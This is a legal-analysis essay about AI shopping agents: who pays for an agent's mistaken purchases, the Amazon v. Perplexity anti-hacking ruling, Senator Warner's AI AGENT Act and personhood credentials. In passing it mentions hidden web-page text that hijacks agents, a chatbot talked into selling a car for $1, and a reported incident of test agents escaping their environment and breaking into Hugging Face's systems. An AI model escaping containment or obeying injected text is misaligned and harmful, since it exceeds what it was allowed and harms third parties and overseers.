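Some commentators read the section more generously. Stern and Greenwood, in *From Fine Print to Machine Code*, give the example of a shopping assistant that buys 100 self-heating mugs instead of one. They say that users can reverse a purchase if the assistant provided no way to prevent or correct the error. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* agrees and adds that this is true "even if the user made the error." But under the statute, the right exists only if the individual made the error.

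Their reading might still work if the assistant is treated as the electronic agent of the AI company that runs it. Ana would then have been dealing with another person's agent when she gave it instructions. But section 10(2) would require her to notify the AI company and return what she received from it, which suggests that the section cancels her dealings with that company and not with the shop.

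The generous reading would give AI companies a reason to add confirmation screens, as both commentaries recommend. But if they didn't, much of the cost would fall on the shop, which would have to take back 90 or 100 mugs because of a design it did not choose. The companies should add the screens anyway, because a customer who has seen and approved "100 mugs, $1,500" has little basis for disputing the order.

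### What the law of mistake offers

Under the summary of American contract law that Stern and Greenwood use, a party can be released from a contract because of her own mistake if the mistake concerned a basic assumption, made the deal worse for her, and was not a risk she bore. The other party must also have had reason to know of the mistake, or enforcing the contract must be unconscionable (grossly unfair).

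Ana meets the first two conditions fairly easily, since she assumed she was buying 10 mugs and now owes an extra $1,350. Whether she accepted the risk of the mistake is harder to decide. Stern and Greenwood ask whether AI agents' mistakes are so well known that users accept the risk simply by using an agent. If so, users will lose protection as the public learns that agents make mistakes, even if the agents improve.

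The shop's knowledge is also hard to assess. An employee who saw an order for 100 mugs from a private address might have called to check, but no employee did see it. A court would have to decide whether a shop has reason to know something that its software could easily have flagged. Ana could usually return the mugs under the shop's returns policy, but she would be in more trouble if the order were for 100 nonrefundable tickets.

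Proskauer lists mistakes that a seller could not have noticed. An agent might book a cheap hotel room in Queens for someone whose conference is in lower Manhattan. Or, if asked to buy shares in a company that is not publicly traded, it might invent a ticker symbol that happens to belong to another company. Because neither order would look odd to the seller, the user would normally be bound and could only try to recover the loss from the agent's developer, whose terms of service probably disclaim responsibility.

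### The defenses that UETA left out

The drafters assumed that a program could act only within its "preset programming," but they wrote in their comment on the definition that electronic agents might one day act "autonomously, and not just automatically." Citing a 1996 article, they mentioned computers that could learn from experience and write new instructions for themselves. If that happened, they wrote, courts could interpret the definition "accordingly."

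This is probably enough to bring language models within the definition, but it does not settle how a court should treat a model's actions when its user did not expect them. According to TinyFish, an early working-group memorandum to the drafters suggested treating an agent's operations as the user's acts while preserving four defenses: lack of authority, malfunction, hijacking by an outsider, and "unpredictable operation," but the Act contains no such list.

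The fourth defense would have been difficult to apply to modern agents. A language model can give different answers to the same request, so almost everything it does is unpredictable in some sense. Unless a court limited the defense to serious surprises, Ana could have used it to escape nearly any purchase she regretted. The hijacking defense looks more useful today, since a malicious web page can contain hidden text that an agent follows as if its user had written it.

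A separate model law, the Uniform Computer Information Transactions Act (UCITA), gives judges more freedom. Only Virginia and Maryland adopted it, and it applies to contracts for software and other computer information. Under the Code of Virginia's *Offer and acceptance; electronic agents*, two electronic agents can form a contract, but a court "may grant appropriate relief" if their operations resulted from "fraud, electronic mistake, or the like."

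If Ana's agent bought 100 software licenses instead of 10 from a vendor's automated system in Virginia, she could ask for relief without proving every element of the law of mistake. A judge might cancel 90 of the licenses, since taking them back would cost the vendor almost nothing. However, neither side can predict what a judge will find appropriate. The rule also applies only when both sides use electronic agents, so it would not cover an agent's mistake in dealing with a human seller.

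Under another rule in the same section, a term that a human adds is not part of the contract if he has reason to know that the electronic agent cannot react to it. A customer who typed "free delivery, please" into a web form in 2000 gained no right to free delivery. A sales agent built on a language model can read the request and agree to it, so the same words may now become part of the contract.

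### Quoine v. B2C2: ether at 250 times the market price

The most important court decision on mistakes in automated contracts is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). No human on either side knew about the disputed contracts when the software made them.

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and also placed most of the orders that kept its market active. On April 13, 2017, it changed some passwords but forgot to update its own trading program, which could then no longer read prices on other exchanges. The market ran out of normal orders. Six days later, Quoine's platform calculated that two customers who had borrowed ether might be unable to repay it, and automatically bought ether for them at the best price available.

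That price came from B2C2, a trading firm. Its programmer, Maxime Boonen, had given its software a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether so that it could keep running if the market was empty. The market rate was about 0.04 bitcoin. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold about 309 ether, worth about 12 bitcoin, for 3,092 bitcoin. Quoine canceled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

The court held that Quoine had broken its contract with B2C2. Under the contract's terms, completed orders were "irreversible," and Quoine had no right to cancel them on its own. Quoine argued that the trades were void because the two customers had made a mistake that B2C2 knew about. The majority had to decide whose knowledge counted when only programs had traded. B2C2's software was deterministic, meaning the same input always produced the same output, so the majority looked at what its programmer knew.

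According to WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal Clarifies Application of Unilateral Mistake in Algorithmic Trading*, the test was whether the programmer knew that only someone acting under a mistake would ever accept the offer, and whether he acted to take advantage of that. The relevant period ran from when he wrote the program until the contract was formed. Boonen did not have that knowledge. Asia Law Network explains that the court also held that the customers were mistaken about how the platform worked, not about the terms of the trades. One judge, Jonathan Mance, dissented. He thought a reasonable trader who learned of these prices would have realized at once that something had gone badly wrong.

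Ana would almost certainly lose under the majority's test. The programmer of the mug shop's checkout knew that some customers want 100 mugs, so he could not have known that every such order was a mistake.

The test is difficult to apply when the other side uses an AI agent. If a shop's language model offers a price, no programmer chose that price or the conditions for offering it, so there may be nobody whose knowledge a court can examine. *Quoine* left this problem open, and *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law*, a Singapore law article, discusses it. Mance's approach would be easier to apply to AI agents because, however the software works, a court can ask what a reasonable trader would have thought.

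### The UN's model law

The UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024. UNCITRAL (2025) published the text with a guide for legislators.

It replaces "electronic agent" with "automated system," which it defines as a computer system that can act "without the necessary review or intervention of a natural person." The definition includes the word "necessary" so that human oversight alone does not exclude a system. Ana's agent is an automated system even when she approves the tickets, because it can buy them without her. This is a small improvement on UETA, whose definition seems to depend on what happened in each transaction.

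The definition also covers systems that can give different outputs for the same input. The drafters avoided the word "autonomous" and wrote of a system's "actions" instead of its "decisions" because they did not want to imply that software has a will of its own.

Article 7 includes an attribution rule that appears only in a comment to UETA. If the parties have agreed on a procedure for attributing the system's actions, that procedure applies. Otherwise an action belongs to "the person who uses the system for that purpose." The guide lists factors that may identify this person, including who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. In Ana's case, these factors mostly point to her, although the company behind the agent controls much of how it works. The rule doesn't affect any claim she has against that company.

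A court may not refuse to attribute an action solely because its outcome was unexpected. But the model law separates attribution from its consequences, so a court can attribute the order for 100 mugs to Ana and she can still have a defense.

Article 8 provides such a defense, which each country can choose to adopt or leave out. The other party may not rely on an automated system's action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that the user did not expect it.

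This rule would work well against someone who exploits a malfunctioning chatbot. In December 2023 a user persuaded a California car dealer's chatbot to agree to sell him a Chevrolet Tahoe for $1. The dealer could not reasonably have expected the chatbot to agree, and the user obviously knew it. Ana's case is weaker, since the shop may have no reason to suspect that 100 mugs surprised her. If the agent had ordered 10,000 mugs for delivery to a one-bedroom apartment, she would have a good chance.

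Article 8 might also have helped Quoine. Under Article 8, B2C2 could lose if it should have known that the two customers did not expect to pay 250 times the market price, while the majority in the Singapore case required more than that. But the parties can agree to exclude Article 8, and a court might treat a platform's rule that trades are irreversible as such an agreement.

The case against Article 8 is that it creates a special rule for machines, when UNCITRAL normally tries to apply the same contract law whether or not humans are involved. Some people who worked on the text also thought existing law on mistake was enough. That is why the article is optional. It seems worth having where the law of mistake requires proof that the other party actually knew of the mistake, and less necessary in the United States, where it can be enough that the other party had reason to know.

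The model law has no force until a legislature enacts it. Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade* describes a new text intended to help Commonwealth countries adopt UNCITRAL's recent model laws, including this one. UNCITRAL is also discussing whether to combine its electronic-commerce texts into one, which UNCITRAL (2026) expects would make them easier to enact. In the United States, the Uniform Law Commission, which drafted UETA under an earlier name, has a committee on AI in state government, according to its *Study Committees*. It does not appear to have announced a revision of UETA's rules on electronic agents.

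### Moffatt and the lack of newer rulings

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the chatbot case mentioned earlier, was about negligence, not whether a chatbot can make a contract, although people often cite it as proof that a company is bound by what its AI says. The British Columbia tribunal called the chatbot "still just a part" of the airline's website (quoted in Low 2024, *Re*).

The discount was a bereavement fare for Jake Moffatt, who was flying to his grandmother's funeral. *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man* (Thompson, 2024) reports that the tribunal held that Air Canada owed chatbot users a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The tribunal awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages.

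Negligence depends on how careful the company was, so Moffatt might have lost if Air Canada had tested the chatbot thoroughly and it had still given one wrong answer. UETA's attribution rule, by contrast, binds a user to her program's offer however careful she was. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, calls the decision an incremental step from earlier cases about preprogrammed tools, which seems right. The small-claims decision also does not bind other courts.

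No American court appears to have decided in 2025 or 2026 whether a user is bound by an AI agent's mistaken purchase. Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity involves a shopping agent, but the dispute is about the agent's access to Amazon's website, not the validity of its purchases. The law firm FBT Gibbons expects courts to apply existing contract doctrine when such cases arrive, or, as Patel (2026) puts it in *Contracting By Agent*, "familiar doctrine applied to unfamiliar facts."

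### Should the user always be bound?

Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, two American law professors, favor strict attribution. According to TinyFish's summary, they argue that contract law depends on what people communicate, not on what they privately intend. A person who uses an AI agent to make contracts therefore cannot escape those contracts by saying she did not know what the agent was doing.

The rule protects people like the bicycle seller, who sees only the offer, not Ana's instructions. It also removes the temptation to lie about those instructions. If Ana could cancel whenever her agent had exceeded them, she could buy several concert tickets, wait to see whether their price fell, and then claim that she had wanted only one. The seller would find it hard to disprove this, because Ana or her AI company would hold the instructions and the agent's logs. Users who have to pay for their agents'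 mistakes also have a reason to set spending limits and choose reliable products.

That last argument has limits, because Ana cannot inspect or retrain the model. Its developer can, but strict attribution puts no direct pressure on the developer if its terms of service pass the loss back to her. Proskauer notes a related weakness in UETA's claim that intention comes from the "programing and use" of a machine. The claim assumes that the person who programs the machine and the person who uses it want the same thing. If a developer programmed a shopping agent to prefer sellers who pay the developer, it would be odd to treat the resulting purchase as purely an expression of the user's intention.

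Some scholars would use tort law instead when agents bargain with little human review. Courts would then ask who caused a loss and who could have prevented it, which could hold the developer liable more directly. It would also make ordinary purchases less certain, since a shop could not be sure an order was binding until it knew how carefully everyone had behaved. The law could avoid that problem by binding Ana to the shop and letting her recover her loss from a careless developer, but only if a court or legislature stopped developers from disclaiming all responsibility.

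Strict attribution is easier to defend for the price and quantity, which a user can check, than for the small print. Section 14 allows a contract to form even if nobody on Ana's side saw the terms, but other law determines what those terms are. Patel gives the example of a household agent that replaces an unavailable product with a similar one whose terms turn a single purchase into a recurring subscription.

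Courts usually enforce standard online terms because the customer had a chance to read them before clicking. Patel argues that this reasoning is weaker if only the agent visited the checkout page. The user would then have a better argument that the process was unfair, although she would normally also have to show that the terms were one-sided. The shop could reply that she chose not to visit the page herself, and that she should not get better terms than a customer who clicked "I agree" without reading. That is a good answer for an ordinary delivery clause, but a weaker one for a subscription she never asked for, because the shop could email her and wait for her to confirm.

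## Amazon v. Perplexity: whose visit is it when an agent shops?

Contract law can bind Ana to what her agent buys, but it does not determine whether a shop must let the agent in. Amazon took that question to court in November 2025, when it sued the AI company Perplexity. Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser with an optional AI agent called the Assistant, which can find products and buy them through a user's Amazon account. Amazon sued under an anti-hacking law, so the case depended on whether the customer or Perplexity was entering Amazon's computers.

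### How Comet shops on Amazon

Amazon told Perplexity both before and after Comet's launch that it did not allow Perplexity's AI products in its store, according to SCC Online's *AI assistant or user* (2026). It also tried technical blocks and sent a cease-and-desist letter, but Comet's Assistant kept shopping there. SiliconANGLE's *Court rules Perplexity's AI bots can stay on Amazon* (2026) reports that Perplexity accused Amazon of bullying.

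Much of the dispute concerned identification. Browsers send websites a user-agent string, a line of text that names the software making the request. Perplexity chose not to send a string that would show when the Assistant was active. Amazon wanted such a string so that it could block the Assistant without blocking the customer. Bloomberg Law's *Ninth Circuit Weighs AI Shopping Fraud Case* (2026) reports that Amazon also objected to Comet's sending sensitive data to Perplexity.

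Suppose Ana asks the Assistant to find mugs on Amazon. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) sets out how the system works, which comes to four steps:

1. Comet runs on Ana's laptop and loads a page from Amazon, as any browser would.
2. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it from her laptop to Perplexity's servers.
3. Perplexity's servers send back an instruction, such as to click on a certain set of mugs.
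4. The Assistant carries out the instruction in Comet, and Comet asks Amazon for the next page.

Perplexity's servers therefore direct the clicks but never exchange data with Amazon's servers.

### The district court: the user's consent is not the site's

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986 punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorization, or goes beyond the access they have, and so obtains information. It is a criminal law, but a company that has lost at least $5,000 within a year can also sue under it. Amazon added a claim under California's equivalent, which also covers people who cause unauthorized access without carrying it out themselves.

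Both sides had to deal with *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a decision of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Power ran a website that gathered a person's social media accounts in one place. With its users' permission, it used their Facebook accounts to send invitations to their friends. Facebook sent a cease-and-desist letter and blocked Power's internet address, but Power switched addresses and continued. The court held that Power had no authorization once it received the letter, even though its users still consented to the access. The judges compared Power to someone who borrows a friend's key to a safe-deposit box and arrives at the bank with a shotgun. The bank can eject the borrower and forbid him to return, even though the friend gave him permission to open the box.

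Amazon's case looked much like *Power Ventures*. Perplexity's users were willing, but Amazon had sent a letter and put up technical blocks, and Perplexity carried on. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), no court had previously applied *Power Ventures* to AI agents. On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney did so and granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies until the case is decided. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that she thought Amazon would probably win because it had not authorized Perplexity, even if its customers had.

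In *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, McCarthy (2026) again calls her order "a shockingly poor effort" to apply the CFAA to AI agents. That seems harsh. The order was short and did not examine who had gained access, but neither did *Power Ventures*, and a trial judge has to follow the appeals court. Ballard Spahr (2026) notes that the order never took effect because the Ninth Circuit suspended it while Perplexity appealed.

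### The Ninth Circuit: the user makes the visit

At the June hearing, Judge Eric Tung said it could be that "the user is giving the key to Perplexity," which then enters Amazon's computers, according to Stockopedia. On that view, Perplexity would be in the same position as the man at the bank. On August 4, 2026, the panel, which included Tung, adopted a different view and canceled the injunction.

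The judges first considered the meaning of "access," which the Supreme Court had described in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) as entering a computer system or part of one. They found that Perplexity itself had not entered Amazon's system, because its servers never communicated directly with Amazon's.

The judges then asked whether Perplexity had accessed Amazon's computers by using the Assistant as its tool. They again said no, because the user had accessed them with the Assistant's help. Perplexity's receiving screenshots and sending instructions did not alone amount to access. The Assistant could not be the one that accessed them either, because the CFAA applies to "whoever" accesses a computer, which the judges took to mean a person. They wrote that the Assistant, however advanced, was "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes."

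Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) describes how the panel dealt with the earlier cases. In *Power Ventures*, the court had mostly addressed authorization and had assumed that Power accessed Facebook. Power's own systems had also caused messages to appear on Facebook without going through a user's machine. In *Meta v. BrandTotal* (2022), a trial court had found no access by a company whose browser extension only collected data that Facebook had already sent to the user. The panel acknowledged that the Assistant does more, but saw the same lack of direct contact between the company and the website.

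Amazon's claim under California law failed for the same reason. The judges agreed that the state defines access more broadly, but said the question was still which person had accessed the computer or caused the access.

### Lenity and the risk to users

The panel also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve a real ambiguity in a criminal law in the defendant's favor. The same words of the CFAA apply in criminal and civil cases, so Perplexity could benefit from the rule in a civil suit. The judges worried that if the Assistant's visits were unauthorized access by Perplexity, a customer who started one might be guilty of helping with a crime. They doubted that Congress had meant to expose people to prosecution for shopping with an AI browser.

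This reasoning protects Ana better than it protects Perplexity. Lenity exists partly to give people fair warning of what is criminal, and Perplexity had lawyers and several warnings from Amazon. But the warnings did not make the statute any clearer, because Amazon was saying what it wanted, not what Congress had prohibited.

Amazon's evidence of harm was also weak. Amazon argued, for example, that the Assistant might not choose the best product or price. The panel thought customers would blame the Assistant for that, since they had chosen to use it. It also found the evidence of cybersecurity risks limited.

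### What the ruling leaves open

The judges wrote that they were not creating "a new legal regime governing agentic AI." Their holding covers access under the two anti-hacking laws, on the facts before them, and does not protect Perplexity from other claims, such as tort claims. They added in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through the terms of service its users accept. The ruling concerned only a temporary order, so Amazon could produce better evidence at trial.

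Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case on August 18, arguing that the decision strips website owners of control over which agents can enter their systems, according to EcomCrew's *Perplexity Just Won the Appeal Amazon's Court Order Was Waiting On*. Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI* reports that Amazon called the Assistant "uniquely reckless." The court left the ruling in place on September 10, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The case has returned to the district court, and there appears to be no final judgment yet.

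### Perplexity is a person too

The conclusion that the Assistant is not a person is hard to dispute, but it does not show that the user rather than Perplexity made the visit. The definition of "whoever" that the panel cited includes any "individual, corporation, company, association, firm," and Perplexity is a corporation. If the Assistant is only a tool, either Ana or Perplexity could be the person using it, and the word "whoever" does not help a court choose between them.

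The definition is also odd to cite, since it comes from 18 U.S.C. § 921, which defines terms for the federal chapter on firearms. This makes little practical difference, because the Dictionary Act has nearly the same list for federal law generally. The CFAA's own definition of "person" is slightly broader and ends with any "legal or other entity." A lawyer might argue that software is an "other entity," although everything listed before that phrase is a human being or an organization.

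Much of the conclusion therefore had to rest on the fact that Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's. That fact alone is not enough. Suppose a criminal infects a thousand home computers and orders them to break into a bank's system, without ever connecting to the bank himself. By the same reasoning, the computers' owners broke in and he did not, which nobody would accept. Those owners never asked for the attack, whereas Ana asked the Assistant to go to Amazon. Who directed the visit should therefore count most, and the route the data took is at best a clue to that.

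It is harder to tell who directs the visit than the panel's opinion suggests. Ana names the shop and the product, but Perplexity's servers determine which pages the browser opens and which buttons it presses. If a company steered a car by remote control to a passenger's chosen destination, in ordinary speech either could be the one who "drove" into the parking lot. The panel had good reasons to attribute the visit to the user, including lenity and the fact that the browser and the Amazon account were hers. Its answer is less convincing under the California law, because a company that chooses every click has arguably caused the access.

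### When the agent runs elsewhere or decides more

Many agents do not run on the user's computer. OpenAI's Operator, for example, worked in a browser on OpenAI's servers, so shops received its requests from OpenAI. The two arrangements may look identical to a user, but they could have different results under the panel's reasoning, as the table shows.

| Arrangement | Computer that contacts Amazon | Who chooses Amazon | Who makes the access |
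|---|---|---|---|
| Ana tells Comet to find mugs on Amazon | Ana's | Ana | Ana, according to the Ninth Circuit |
| Ana gives the same instruction to an agent on the provider's servers | The provider's | Ana | Unclear, but the case against the provider is stronger |
| Ana tells an agent on her laptop to keep the kitchen stocked, and it goes to Amazon | Ana's | The agent | Probably Ana, but she may not have intended it |
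| A company sends its own agents to Amazon to study prices | The company's | The company | The company |

In the second row, the provider does communicate directly with Amazon, and a court could hold that *Power Ventures* applies. Wilson Sonsini advises AI companies to avoid such connections for this reason. If the law depended on this connection alone, it would oddly reward companies for moving a browser from one computer to another without changing what the agent does or who asked for it.

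A copyright case offers a way around that. Eric Goldman, the law professor whose blog published McCarthy's article, compares Amazon's case with a dispute over Cablevision's remote video recorder. An appeals court held that customers made the copies because they pressed the button, even though the company owned the machines that stored the programs. By analogy, Ana could be the one who visits Amazon even if the browser is on the provider's server. One objection is that an agent chooses most of its steps, unlike a recorder that does exactly what its button is for.

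Goldman also recalls *Ticketmaster v. RMG* (2007), in which Ticketmaster won against a company that supplied ticket-buying software to brokers. As he understands the facts, the brokers operated the software, but RMG helped by sending their requests through its own internet addresses to avoid blocks. He wonders whether the new ruling means Ticketmaster should have pursued only the brokers. To reconcile the cases, he suggests that a software provider becomes the legally relevant actor once it does enough to help its users. He calls that line "undefined and currently invisible," and expects it to produce inconsistent results and high legal costs.

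The third row raises a different problem because the CFAA covers only intentional access. Ana wanted a full kitchen and may never have thought about Amazon, and her provider did not know about the visit. At the hearing, Judge John Hinderaker asked whether an AI agent ever has intent. If the agent is merely a tool, the answer does not matter, because a tool cannot violate the statute. A court could say that Ana intended the agent to visit whatever shops it needed. That works for an ordinary grocery order, but it would be much less fair if the agent got into a part of a website that was closed to her. In that case, perhaps no one would have intentionally accessed it.

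### What Ana takes on

Under the ruling, users are the ones who access Amazon's computers, so they are not Perplexity's accomplices. Goldman asks whether Amazon could now sue the users instead.

A CFAA claim against Ana would probably fail because she has an account and Amazon lets her open every page the Assistant opens for her. Under *Van Buren*, someone entitled to information does not violate the CFAA by obtaining it for an improper purpose, and using a program Amazon objects to seems no worse. Her position would be weaker if Amazon closed her account and her agent opened another under a false name. On a ticket site, the FTC or state officials could act against her under the BOTS Act if her agent got around a purchase limit.

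Amazon's terms of service are the more realistic threat. If they prohibit agents like the Assistant, Amazon could cancel Ana's account or, in theory, sue her for breach of contract. A lawsuit would make little sense because Ana's mugs have cost Amazon almost nothing, but losing an account with years of orders and digital purchases could be a serious penalty. Amazon would first have to know that she had used an agent, which is difficult without the user-agent string.

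Contract claims can also succeed against a company that has won under the CFAA. In *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2022), the Ninth Circuit held that the CFAA probably did not prohibit collecting data that LinkedIn made public. The trial judge later found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with a $500,000 judgment and a permanent injunction against hiQ, as Ropes & Gray notes. Amazon might find it harder to win a contract claim against Perplexity if only Perplexity's users had accepted Amazon's terms. It could instead argue that Perplexity induces users to break those terms, or that the Assistant interferes with Amazon's servers (trespass to chattels).

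### Should a site be able to refuse agents?

Supporters of Amazon's position stress that a website cannot protect itself from visitors it cannot identify. News/Media Alliance (2026), a publishers' group, argued in a brief that a bot has no authorization if it misidentifies itself to get into a password-protected site, and that such bots harm publishers. A newspaper that sells subscriptions to human readers has a reason to care whether a program reads its articles and sends copies to an AI company.

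EFF supported Perplexity and thinks the ruling is right both legally and technically, because users, not Perplexity, operate the Assistant. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which also filed a brief, considers it a win for "user control" and for journalists and researchers who study online platforms. These groups worry that websites could use criminal law to enforce their preferences. If Amazon could make a tool illegal by sending a letter, it could outlaw a program that compares its prices as easily as one that endangers its customers.

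Neither side's case is really about what kind of thing the Assistant is. Amazon's request that agents identify themselves is modest, but Amazon wants this so that it can turn them away. If agents are likely to be blocked once identified, there is a strong incentive to disguise them. A rule that required agents to identify themselves and barred large platforms from rejecting them without good cause would address the stronger part of each side's argument.

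### The AI AGENT Act

Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, has proposed a rule roughly like this. His AI AGENT Act, S. 5051, would give users a right to delegate their dealings with large platforms to registered agents. Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026) presents it as a way to increase competition, because users could change agents without losing access to the platforms.

The *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (Warner, 2026), a discussion draft, calls such a program a "custodial user agent." A user must have "expressly authorized" the software to deal with a platform on the user's behalf, in a way that is transparent, documented, limited in scope and revocable. The right applies to platforms with more than 50 million US customers or subscribers. An agent could manage a user's purchases, posts and settings "on the same terms as a user," but could not do anything the user could not.

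The draft would require an agent's provider to register with the FTC before the agent could connect. It counts a user who runs an agent only for herself as a provider, so Ana would have to register even if she built her own from free components. That seems excessive for someone buying mugs, although the FTC could let providers register by certifying their own compliance.

Platforms could still set security standards, charge reasonable fees for heavy use, and refuse agents that were unregistered or repeatedly helped with fraud. A platform that refused an agent for failing those standards would have to report its reasons to the FTC, and the provider could appeal.

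Unlike the Ninth Circuit's ruling, the bill does not address agents that control a user's browser and deal with a platform "as" the user, as Comet does (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). It would instead have agents enter through a separate "door," an interface where the platform can recognize them, apply special security rules and cut off their access. This would largely solve Amazon's identification problem for agents that use the interface. But providers that register take on duties and oversight, which they can avoid by keeping their agents in the user's browser. Some may prefer to do that unless the separate interface is clearly better.

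### Duties for software

The draft places its main duties on the agent itself. A custodial user agent "shall" protect the user's data, follow her directions and reasonable expectations, keep records, and act with the care of "an ordinarily prudent person." It may not benefit itself at her expense. These duties resemble those a human agent owes a principal. But the draft's penalties apply to a "person" who violates the Act, and a program cannot pay a fine.

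The provider's responsibility is narrower. It must take reasonable measures to make its agents comply, and the draft attributes the agents' violations to the provider when they form "a pattern or practice." Suppose Ana's agent ignores her instructions once and orders 100 mugs instead of 10. The agent has violated a duty, but the FTC may have no one to penalize if the provider's measures were reasonable and the mistake was isolated. The draft could have avoided this problem by saying "a provider shall ensure," since that would put the duty on the provider, as the EU's disclosure rule does.

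Ana would still not know whether she had to pay for the mugs. Davis Wright Tremaine says the bill does not address when an agent legally binds its user, or who bears the loss when an agent exceeds its authority. A right to delegate "on the same terms as a user" might suggest that the agent's purchases count as hers, but that right concerns what the agent can do on the platform and would be a weak basis for deciding a contract dispute. Her dispute would have to be decided under existing contract law. The discussion draft would only set up a group of federal agencies to propose ways of preventing harm from agents that act because of "fraud, misuse, or genuine mistake."

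Platforms have a stronger objection on security. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that requiring platforms to admit outside agents might give attackers more ways in. On the day Warner introduced the bill, OpenAI reported that agents it was testing had escaped their test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Warner cited the attack in support of his AI bills, and it shows why registration and audit records could be useful. But according to Tech Policy Press' *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray Into Agentic AI Regulation*, safeguards the plan depends on, including privacy and security protections for agents' dealings with platforms and consumers, are not yet in place. The draft would give the National Institute of Standards and Technology 180 days to identify or write the technical standards, including ones for checking who an agent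 is and what its user has authorized.

Warner introduced the bill on July 21, 2026, and the Senate referred it to its Commerce Committee (U.S. Senate, *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, 2026). If Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027, he will have to introduce it again.

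## Personhood credentials and agents that carry them

Amazon wanted Perplexity's agent to identify itself as software, but a ticket seller that limits each customer to two tickets needs to know how many people are behind the agents that visit it. Personhood credentials, which can prove that someone is human without naming them, are meant to solve the ticket seller's problem.

*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) uses "person" to mean a human being and takes no position on whether AI should ever have legal personhood. A company cannot hold such a credential. A program does not become a person by carrying Ana's, so a Utah agency that accepted the credential from her agent would not be recognizing AI as a person.

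### How a website checks for a human

The issuer of a personhood credential certifies that it believes the holder is a real person who has not already received one from it. The issuer can be a government, a company or another organization, and it does not have to use biometrics. Adler and colleagues also require each issuer to give a person at most one credential and to take steps against transfer and theft, such as making credentials expire. They further require that the holder get a separate pseudonym on each website, and that nobody be able to use the credential to link these pseudonyms, even if the websites and the issuer share their records.

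Personhood credentials rely on the fact that AI in 2024 could not pass for a human in a physical meeting or break strong cryptography.

World ID, from a company that OpenAI's Sam Altman co-founded, shows how such a system can work. Tools for Humanity, which develops it, describes the main parts in its user terms. For Ana, there would be four steps:

1. She visits an Orb, a device that scans her irises, and the system checks that the same irises have not enrolled before.
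2. Her phone keeps a secret random number, and World adds a hash of that number to a public list. A hash is a scrambled version that nobody can practically turn back into the original.
3. When a website asks whether she is human, her phone produces a zero-knowledge proof, which proves a statement without revealing the data behind it. The statement is that she has the secret behind one of the hashes on the list. The website does not learn which one.
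4. Her phone also calculates a code for that website and that action, so the website can tell if the same credential comes back.

In the version documented in Worldcoin's *Protocol Internals*, the formula for the code is simple:

code = H(secret, scope)

H is a hash function, and the scope is a public value that depends on the app and the action. The proof must also show that the code and the entry on the list come from the same secret. Otherwise, Ana could invent a new secret for every visit.

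Suppose the scope is "tickets for Friday's concert." Ana's phone produces the same code each time she tries to buy them, so the seller can count her purchases without knowing her name. According to Nethermind's *Nullifier Tracking*, a different action produces a different code. A bicycle marketplace therefore cannot match its code for Ana with the ticket seller's.

The Ethereum Foundation points out that the scope has to be neither too broad nor too narrow. If the ticket company used one scope for everything it sold, it could build a list of every concert Ana attended. If it used a new scope for each order, she would look like a new customer every time.

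World has since changed this design. The earlier version used an open protocol called Semaphore, according to The Block (2026). Mobile ID World's *World Ships World ID 4.0 App With Zoom, DocuSign Integrations* reports that users can now replace their keys, use several devices and recover an account. The new version also generates single-use codes to prevent tracking across services. A seller that limits purchases still needs to recognize returning customers, so it has to decide how much of a customer's activity to link.

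### Enrollment, presence and authorization

A valid proof shows only that a human enrolled and that whoever sent the proof had access to the secret, not that a human is present now or authorized what the account is doing.

If Ana enrolls in March and lends her unlocked phone to her brother in June, the website receives the same kind of proof as when she uses the phone herself. It would also receive a valid proof if she sold access to her account, if a thief had the phone and its passcode, or if an AI agent controlled the phone. In each case the proof correctly shows that a person enrolled, but it doesn't show who or what is using the credential now.

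| What the website checks | Did a human enroll? | Is a human present? | Did she authorize this purchase? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A valid proof from a phone | Yes | Unknown | Unknown |
| A face check at login, matched to the person who enrolled | Yes | Yes, at login | Unknown |
| A face check, then approval of "2 tickets, $180" | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the screen was accurate |

Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms" to appear if websites let people use a credential without limits. Workers would verify one account after another and hand them to bots. The paper proposes limiting the use of each credential and requiring regular re-authentication, which would make lending a credential less convenient.

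The history of Idena, a blockchain network launched in August 2019, suggests that re-authentication is not enough. Idena was designed to give every human one account, one vote and an equal reward. Every one to three weeks, participants had to solve six picture puzzles within two minutes, at the same time as everyone else. Bots could not do this during the period studied, and few humans could do it for more than one account. Idena also discouraged account sales by locking up a fifth of each account's earnings. A seller could destroy the account after the sale by withdrawing that money, so buyers had little reason to trust sellers.

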